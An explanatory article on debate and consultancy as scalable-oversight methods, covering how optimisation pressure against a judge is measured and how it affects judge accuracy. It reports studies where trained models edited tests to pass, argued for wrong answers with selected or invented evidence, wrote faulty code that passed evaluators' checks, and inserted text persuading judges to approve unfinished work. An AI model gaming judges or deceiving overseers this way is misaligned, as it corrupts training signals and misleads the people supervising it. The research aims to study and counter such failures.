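# How optimisation pressure affects judge accuracy in debate and consultancy

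## Debate, consultancy and the judge

Debate and consultancy are procedures in which a judge, either a person or a model, decides whether an AI model's answer is right despite knowing less or reasoning less well than that model. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two models argue against each other and the judge decides which one is right. Both belong to *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors could not do or check unaided. In either procedure, developers can select or train the arguing models to win the judge's approval. Experiments have produced mixed results on how this affects the judge's accuracy.

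### Why the judge may be the weaker party

A program can grade some work automatically, by comparing a numerical answer with the known one or running a test suite on a piece of code. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts such checks among the main drivers of recent AI progress. Summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values can't be checked this way, so a developer has to ask a person or a model to grade them. Human experts are expensive, and they may not know the answers to hard enough questions. A model used as the judge will often be an older one, since the newest model is the one in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, regard this use of a previous-generation judge as a natural way for AI development to proceed.

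A judge's mistake matters more when the verdict serves as a reward than when it only settles one question. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each of which receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the judge has a systematic weakness, such as a preference for long or confident answers, training will tend to increase the share of outputs that exploit it. This happens even with automatic graders. In slightly misconfigured coding environments, for example, models often edit the tests so that they always pass. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

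### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models as well as question them. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human reads the exchange and picks the winner. Training pushes each agent to maximise its chance of winning. The agents learn by self-play, the method used to train the strongest Go programs.

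In one of their examples, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. At each step, the human might have settled on an answer because they lacked a fact that the next speaker supplied. The debate ends when neither agent expects another statement to change the human's mind, and by then the dispute is narrow enough for a human to judge.

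The scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. If that holds, the best way to win is to be honest, and after training a user can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate. Irving and colleagues offered an analogy from complexity theory and a small experiment with images of digits to support the claim, but said that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

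### One question under both protocols

To test the claim, an experimenter needs questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that knowing more stands in for thinking better. Most of the early experiments created this *information asymmetry* with one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts that average roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About half are in the HARD subset, made up of questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds for each. When new readers had unlimited time, their majority vote was correct on 89.1% of this subset.

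In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took HARD questions about science fiction stories, kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and hid the story from the judge. They also introduced consultancy as a comparison, to show what an opponent adds. One question about "The Cool War", a farce about rival spies, was why the Russian agent Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

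**Consultancy.** The experimenters randomly assign the consultant one of the two answers, in this case the wrong one. The consultant has read the story. The judge sees only the question and the two answers, and begins by stating a probability for each answer. The consultant and judge then take turns. The consultant writes up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotations that the software certifies as verbatim. The judge replies with questions and updated probabilities, and decides whether to continue.

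In this session the consultant relied on Pashkov's remark to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge was suspicious, asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other answer, and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. After eleven speeches the judge ended the session with 60% confidence in the wrong answer, noting that evidence might still be hidden. The consultant had in fact withheld the passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car.

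In debate, two debaters have read the story and each defends one answer. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, the first debater and the second debater then take turns. The judge reads each pair of speeches together, because a liar often takes longer to write and the delay could reveal who is lying. Each debater has 750 characters per speech, 250 of them for quotations, so a round can hold as much text and evidence as a round of consultancy.

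The debater for the wrong answer used the same remark about disturbances, and after the opening statements the judge gave that answer a 70% probability. The other debater then quoted the passage where Pashkov drops the invoice on the front seat of the stolen car, and pointed out that this happened after the sale. After three rounds, the judge gave the right answer a 99% probability. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand, so they illustrate how an opponent can help the judge but don't measure how often this happens.

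Debaters are scored on how well they persuade the judge, and the judge is scored on reaching the correct answer. A debater's score is log₂ *p*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, whether or not the answer is correct. If the judge ends at 99% for one answer, the debater defending it scores about −0.01 and the other scores about −6.6. The judge's score is log₂ *p*\* − 0.05*t*, where *p*\* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. When models are trained as debaters, the training reward plays the role of these scores.

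### Forms of the two protocols

Other experiments vary this arrangement, and a result from one form may not carry over to another.

Assigning sides guarantees that one debater is right and one is wrong, and that a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%. It also makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, since ordinary training does not make a model defend an answer it would reject. In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared assigned sides with sides the model chooses. In their *open consultancy*, the consultant defends the answer it would itself give; in *open debate*, one debater does so and the other takes the opposite side. They took the open results from existing assigned-side sessions, keeping those in which the side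 matched the answer the model gave when asked directly.

The open consultant's answer was right on 88% of questions about a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always believed the open consultant would therefore get the same scores without detecting any errors. The actual judges were about as easily convinced when the open consultant was wrong as when it was right.

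A second choice is whether the judge compares two rival answers or rules on one. Multiple-choice questions come with rival answers, but requests for a proof or a program do not. For these open tasks, a *proposer* writes an answer, a *critic* comments on it, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer solves a competition-style mathematics problem and the judge votes eight times. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six favourable votes give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gains as much when the judge rejects a correct solution as when it rejects a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues used a milder version, in which the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. Rejecting the answer in either version does not show the judge what the right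 answer is, whereas rejecting one of two rival answers means choosing the other.

Studies also differ in whether judges ask questions or only read. Michael and colleagues let judges question the debaters, after pilot debates without a judge's interventions had proved confusing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with and without questions from human judges and, to their surprise, found identical accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, removed the judge's questions from both debate and consultancy. That probably matters more for consultancy, where the judge's questions are the only challenge the consultant faces.

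| Experiments | Whose choice is the answer? | What the judge decides | Does the judge ask questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Experimenter's | Which of two answers is right | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Experimenter's | Which of two answers is right | In consultancy, and in one form of debate |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Experimenter's; model's own in the open forms | Which of two answers is right | In consultancy only |
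| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Experimenter's | Which of two answers is right | No |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Model's own | Whether one answer is right | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Model's own | Whether one answer is right | No |

Consultancy in which the model chooses its own answer is close to standard practice, which makes it a realistic control for debate, the proposed alternative. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes an answer and a judge model's score for it is the reward. This is consultancy in which the model chooses its answer, speaks once and takes no questions, and Elasky and colleagues also treat RLAIF as consultancy. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy with assigned sides as representing the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the people scoring outputs cannot tell true ones from false ones.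 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

### The first comparison of debate with consultancy

Michael and colleagues used human debaters in 2023 because people were the most skilled debaters available. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The study also used GPT-4, prompted but not trained for the role, as a weaker debater and consultant. All judges were human. The results of the 413 sessions were as follows.

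| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), against an estimated ceiling of 92.5%. Debate was also quicker. Under the experiment's scoring rule, a judge who declared 50% at the outset and stopped would have scored −1, and judges did better than that on average only in human debate. With GPT-4 as the expert, there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy.

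Consultancy results depended heavily on whether the consultant was honest. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges that they were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, as in the Pashkov case. In 46% of the human debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. Michael and colleagues expected more skilled consultants to make the first problem worse and more skilled debaters to ease the second, though they added that dishonest debaters would improve too.

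The evidence has several limitations. Debates began in February 2023, but consultancies began only in June, with a somewhat different mix of people. The accuracy gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely significant after correcting for who was judging (p = 0.0487). Judges learned the correct answer after every session and could adjust, which they could not do on questions whose answers nobody knows. The experts' only advantage over the judges was having read the story, and a model that reasons better than its judge may be harder to supervise than one that has only read more.

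Still, the effect of more skilled persuasion on judge accuracy may depend on the protocol. When skilled humans take GPT-4's place, accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, and people differ from GPT-4 in much more than their skill at persuasion; GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may explain much of its weakness as a liar. But the direction of the change may matter more than the level of accuracy. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers behind these experiments, explains why. If the judge finds the truth more often as the debaters get better at winning, that is evidence that developers can safely go on optimising stronger models. If accuracy falls instead, a protocol that works today could fail as the models improve.

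## What optimisation pressure is and how it is varied

Optimisation pressure is how hard the experimenter selects or trains a model's outputs for the judge's approval. Starting with one model and changing only this pressure is a cleaner test than comparing GPT-4 with human debaters. Optimisation pressure describes how an output was produced, which is different from how persuasive it is. A model may persuade a judge easily even if nobody has optimised it to do so, and long training may achieve little if the judge is hard to fool.

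The usual measure of pressure is how far the process has moved the model from its starting point. A language model gives each possible output *y* a probability. If π₀(*y*) is that probability before optimisation and π(*y*) is the probability afterwards, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between them is

KL = Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all outputs and the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If optimisation discards the lower-scoring half of the outputs and doubles the probability of the rest, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

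### Using a stronger model

The simplest way to get more persuasive arguments is to use a more capable model. This resembles what will happen as AI improves, but it changes the model's knowledge, honesty and writing at once, and it does not select for this particular judge's approval.

Some evidence suggests that model size and optimisation pressure act separately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same *reward model*, a model that scores outputs by predicting which ones people would prefer. The larger model started with better outputs and gained less from optimisation. But the quality of both models' outputs peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and actual quality was also nearly the same. This evidence is weak because it covers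 only two model sizes.

### Best-of-N

In best-of-N, the experimenter draws N outputs from a model, scores them with a judge or reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This needs no training, and the experimenter can raise N for one debater without changing it for the other.

The KL formula for best-of-N follows from ranking the outputs. Suppose there are no ties, and let *u* be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws falls below *u* only if all N do, which has probability *u*^N, so its probability density is N*u*^(N−1). The average logarithm of this density is the KL divergence:

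KL = ln N − (N−1)/N.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one unselected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although much earlier work treated it as exact. For example, a model with two equally likely outputs can move by at most 0.69 nats, however large N is, because once both outputs have been drawn, more draws add nothing new. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice, so it suits long arguments better than one-word answers. Beirami and colleagues also derived the ceiling on the win rate, N/(N+1), which applies when the score used for selection also decides the winner.

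Drawing a fresh set of outputs for every value of N would be wasteful. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, sampled 50 answers to each question once and calculated what best-of-*n* would choose from that pool. In a pool of size P, where the highest rank is best, the chance of choosing the item of rank *r* is

(*r*/P)^*n* − ((*r*−1)/P)^*n*.

An item's chance of selection is the probability that none of the *n* draws, made with replacement, beats it, minus the probability that all of them are worse. In a pool of 50, the top answer has a 2% chance of selection at *n* = 1, 18% at *n* = 10 and 33% at *n* = 20. The calculation can be extended to two players by nesting selection among critiques inside selection among answers.

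Even this mild pressure can make the selected answers worse. When Arcadia Alignment used a weak judge to select among answers to ten programming questions, raising *n* from 1 to 20 increased the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct answers. On visual puzzles, however, selection by a weak judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Estimates at high *n* are noisy because they depend on a few top-ranked answers.

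Best-of-N can only select outputs that the model already sometimes produces. It never multiplies an output's probability by more than N, which follows from the ranking argument. A trick that appears in one output per million appears in at most 16 per million under best-of-16. Selection also starts afresh on each question, so a trick that works on one question becomes no more common on the next. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation of using best-of-N as a stand-in for training, since training may favour tricks that work on any question.

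### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* ranks the options by score and then chooses at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their original probabilities. A smaller *q* means more pressure. Selection multiplies the probability of each option in the top fraction by 1/*q* and removes the rest, so no option ends up with more than 1/*q* times its base probability. This limits how much harm the selection can do. If every option has some cost *c*(*y*) that is zero or more and that the score may have missed, then

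expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base model.

For example, if 1% of a model's ordinary outputs mislead the judge, at most 10% of its outputs at *q* = 0.1 will mislead the judge, even if the judge prefers misleading outputs to all others.

Best-of-N has the same cap as a quantiliser when N = 1/*q*, but spreads its choices more widely. Best-of-16 picks from the top sixteenth about 64% of the time, while a quantiliser with *q* = 1/16 always does. The quantiliser's KL divergence is ln(1/*q*), or 2.77 nats here, compared with 1.84 nats for best-of-16.

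The idea came from work on how to limit the damage done by an agent with the wrong objective. *New paper* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post announcing Jessica Taylor's work on quantilisers, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and will do so even if that causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that choosing at random from a trusted set can be safe even if nobody can vouch for each option in it. But someone still has to estimate the expected harm from the base distribution and decide how much risk to accept. If the base model already misleads the judge often, the cap gives little protection.

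### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Training changes the model itself. In preference training, the judge marks some outputs as better than others, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred ones more likely. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model slightly after each batch of scored outputs, over hundreds or thousands of steps. Both can be described as attempts to maximise

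average reward − λ × KL,

where λ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/λ), where *r*(*y*) is its reward. Lowering λ raises the pressure.

Because of the exponential, training can reach outputs that sampling can't. With λ = 0.05, an output that earns one more point of reward than its rivals has its odds multiplied by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. That is enough to make a one-in-a-million trick the normal response. In practice, this happens gradually. Once training has made a mild version of a trick common, the model produces stronger versions, which the next round of training can reward. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, a trick learned on one question can spread to others.

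Many experiments omit the KL penalty, so the length of training largely determines how far the model moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that KL then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. Some changes, such as a new turn of phrase that the judge ignores, increase KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the reward a lot and add little KL. KL is therefore useful for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method, but equal KL from best-of-N and reinforcement learning does not mean the same amount of optimisation.

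Training steps are no better as a common unit. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, against various frozen judges. When the smaller model was trained with the same recipe against two of these judges, one lost 30% of its initial ability to reject wrong answers after about 13 steps and the other after about 49. Steps are even harder to compare across protocols, because a step of debate training may update two roles, each facing a changing opponent, whereas a step of consultancy training updates one model against a fixed target.

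### Win rate and Elo

Some debate experiments, including one by Khan and colleagues, instead plot judge accuracy against the debaters' win rate or *Elo rating*. Elo, which comes from chess, turns match results into a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Both measure how persuasive a debater was against particular opponents and a particular judge, but not how much optimisation that took.

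Measuring optimisation pressure by win rate can hide the effect that an experimenter is looking for. If a protocol resists exploitation, heavy training might barely raise the win rate, and a graph with win rate on the horizontal axis would show a short line without showing how much training was done. In self-play, the win rate can stay level while both players change their strategies, as Kenton and colleagues observe in their 2026 experiments. The alternative is to put the amount of selection or training on the horizontal axis and treat win rate as an outcome alongside accuracy. The results then show separately how persuasive the pressure made the model and how it affected the judge's accuracy.

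### Overoptimisation

When developers optimise a model against an imperfect score, the score tends to keep rising after true quality has peaked and started to fall. This is called *overoptimisation*. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. An overoptimised model scores well on both, but the score no longer tracks what its designers wanted.

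Gao and colleagues measured the curve in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for true quality, and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, from which they trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and scored the results with the gold one. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score *R* followed

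*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-N, and

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here α is the initial rate of gain and β is how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-N, the peak is at *d* = α/2β and its height is α²/4β, so halving β doubles both. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

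Random error in the score can't produce this shape on its own. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing an output with a score one point higher then improves its expected quality by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

This is less than one point but always more than zero, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as outputs move away from those it learned from. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, because that was true of the lengths it had seen. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to failures of this kind. They thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models could.

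*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updates earlier scaling laws to account for the amount of data used to train the reward model. It reports that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of human or simulated comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds about ln M, the reward model provides no reliable signal for further optimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. The relationship closely fitted experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard.

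Overoptimisation also occurs in preference training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The problem has also appeared outside experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it three days later because it would endorse almost anything a user said. According to Lambert, the update had looked good on offline benchmarks and test users had preferred it.

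### When the evaluators are people

These experiments used a model to measure true quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead used tasks with known answers to test whether ordinary training would also mislead human evaluators. In one task, the model answered QuALITY reading questions, cut down to two answer choices each, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes. The other task was programming, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases.

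Wen and colleagues computed the training rewards automatically instead of having people supply them directly. For reading, they used two reward models trained on human judgements, one on people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions and a general one on users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then evaluated outputs from before and after training.

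| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. On questions that it got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The trained models were better at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers, and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

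This is close to consultancy in which the model picks its own side and nobody points out the missing evidence. The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, and the 7-billion-parameter models were small even in 2024, but nobody had instructed the models to deceive.

### Training on a model judge's verdict alone

Model judges show the same weakness, often without any initial improvement in true quality. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer GSM8K problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Preference training then made the model more likely to give the kinds of answer it had accepted. During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not grow, and accuracy rose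 slightly. Rewarding the judge's approval therefore caused the inflated pass rate.

The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 57% of the wrong answers that the model gave before training and 77% of those it gave afterwards. Requiring approval from judges of three different families still let more than half of them through.

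How large the gap can become depends on how often the model is wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*,

which can't exceed 1 − *a*. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem first. That left room for a gap of up to 0.79, and training produced one of 0.74. When the model could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was only 0.09. The headline figures are thus a picture of what can happen at the edge of a model's ability, where its errors are common.

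Selection alone had a similar effect. On programming problems, choosing the judge's favourite among 16 candidates widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of programs that worked rose from 27% to 29%.

On mathematics problems, Zhou reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, which limits its use when the judge is weaker than the model it oversees. On the programming task, the requirement made the smallest judge slightly worse.

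Across Wang's 12 pairings of a model and a judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 0.04, while the judge's acceptance rate increased in every pairing where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 and the judge accepted almost everything. Rewarding correct answers improved the larger model's accuracy by about 0.05 but had no clear effect on the smaller one, so the judge is not the only reason accuracy failed to improve more. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, reward also rose as accuracy fell.

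In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is harder to exploit. They used open-ended requests, with a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained language models against these smaller judges. Judges that scored without reasoning led to overoptimisation at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger ones delayed it and allowed the gold judge's score to peak higher. A KL penalty did not prevent it.

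The gold score kept rising when Liu and colleagues trained models against reasoning judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. But when they read the outputs, they found that the highest-scoring model had learned to avoid the task and add text that persuaded judges to approve of the result. This strategy fooled the gold judge too, even after the experimenters rewrote the judge's instructions to guard against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, where the 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

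Testing the judges on ordinary outputs would not have revealed the difference between them. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did (0.86 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet training against them produced opposite trends in the gold score. The length of training also mattered. The gold score climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, apparently because the models had discovered strategies that worked.

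## What counts as accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. Answer accuracy is how often the answer a model chooses to give is correct, whatever the verdict. The two can move in opposite directions, so whether optimisation seems to help or harm can depend on which one an experiment measures. Experiments that assign the answers can measure only judge accuracy, because the experimenter has already decided how many of the answers are right.

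### Judge accuracy under each protocol

When two debaters defend fixed answers, researchers usually measure accuracy in self-play. Khan and colleagues had each model debate a copy of itself and counted how often the judge chose the correct answer. Because their model judges tended to favour an answer for its position, they had each debate judged twice, with the order of the debaters swapped. Arnesen and colleagues used a judge that gave probabilities, and counted it as correct when it gave the right answer a probability above 50%.

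A consultancy has only one speaker, so both groups ran it for the right answer and for the wrong one, and averaged the results:

judge accuracy = ½ × (share of right consultants believed + share of wrong consultants disbelieved).

A judge who believes 80% of consultants defending right answers and 40% of those defending wrong ones is correct about 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, and so scores ½ × (80% + 60%) = 70%.

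### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge that accepts or rejects a single answer can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. In the three pairings where debate beat consultancy, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate roughly unchanged. Consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the proposer was right.

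Because plain accuracy can favour a judge that leans towards one verdict, Elasky and colleagues reported *macro-F1* instead. For right answers, the F1 score is

2 × right answers accepted / (2 × right answers accepted + false acceptances + false rejections).

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. They are calculated the same way, except that the first counts right answers accepted and the second counts wrong answers rejected. In the three pairings where debate helped, the score for wrong answers rose by 21 to 25 points and the score for right answers by only 4 to 7.

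Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the more harmful mistake in training, but false rejection can do harm too. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each output with others for the same question, so a correct answer that the judge rejects can score below average. Training then makes the model less likely to produce it.

### How the acceptance rate limits accuracy

Some of the relationship between a consultant's success and the judge's accuracy follows from the definitions alone. Suppose a share *p* of all answers is correct and the judge accepts a share *r*. Let *x* be the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and *y* the share that are right but rejected. Then

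*r* = *p* + *x* − *y*, and

accuracy = 1 − (*x* + *y*).

The difference between *r* and *p* is therefore the difference between the two kinds of error. It can't be larger than their sum, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − |*r* − *p*|.

The judge reaches this ceiling only if all its mistakes are of one kind.

In consultancy with assigned sides, *p* is ½ and *r* is the consultant's win rate. If the consultant wins 90% of the time, the judge can't be right more than 60% of the time. If the consultant always wins, accuracy is exactly 50%. Khan and colleagues added this last point to their plot of judge accuracy against the consultant's win rate before fitting a line, so the line's slope partly reflects the arithmetic limit. Their strongest consultants won more than 90% of the time, so accuracy against them had to be below 60%.

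The ceiling also applies when the judge is too sceptical. After Arnesen and colleagues recalibrated their judge to even odds, training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50%. This lifted the ceiling from 86% to about 100%, so the ceiling can't explain why judge accuracy didn't improve in that experiment.

In a debate between unequal opponents, the same limit applies to each debater. If a strong debater is assigned the right answer half the time and wins 90% of its debates, the judge can be right at most 60% of the time. In self-play, each copy wins half its debates on average, so *r* and *p* are both ½ and the limit is 100%, however persuasive the copies have become.

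Debates between a proposer and a critic are different, because the judge accepts or rejects a single answer. If 70% of the proposer's answers are right and a skilled critic reduces the acceptance rate to 20%, judge accuracy can't exceed 50%. Training both roles by self-play doesn't change this, since the roles are unequal even when the same model plays both.

### How well the judge separates right from wrong

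The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers accepted, FN right answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and TN wrong answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong and 0 on average if the judge tosses a coin. The formula gives 0/0 if the judge accepts or rejects every answer. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) shows why 0 is a sensible value in that case. A judge who accepts every answer when 90% are right therefore has an accuracy of 90% but an MCC of 0.

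Suppose a judge hears 100 consultancies, 50 for right answers and 50 for wrong ones, before and after developers make the consultant more persuasive.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 40 | 48 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 20 | 42 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 30 | 8 |
| Consultant's win rate | 60% | 90% |
| Ceiling on judge accuracy | 90% | 60% |
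| Judge accuracy | 70% | 56% |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Accuracy falls by 14 percentage points, mostly because the judge becomes more willing to accept consultants' answers. Suppose the judge accepts every consultant who seems convincing enough, and that how convincing they seem follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The figures from before optimisation then put the averages for right and wrong answers 1.1 standard deviations apart. If that distance stayed the same and the judge lowered its threshold until it accepted 90% of consultants, it would accept about 49 right answers and 41 wrong ones per 100 consultants, and its accuracy would be 58%. The lower threshold therefore accounts for 12 of the 14 points, and the other two come from the judge getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

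If someone acts on the verdicts, all 14 points of lost accuracy matter. The judge could recover most of them by raising its threshold, but no change of threshold can restore a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Once consultants win more than half the time, part of any further fall in accuracy comes from the ceiling, so a fair comparison with debate needs a separate measure of that ability.

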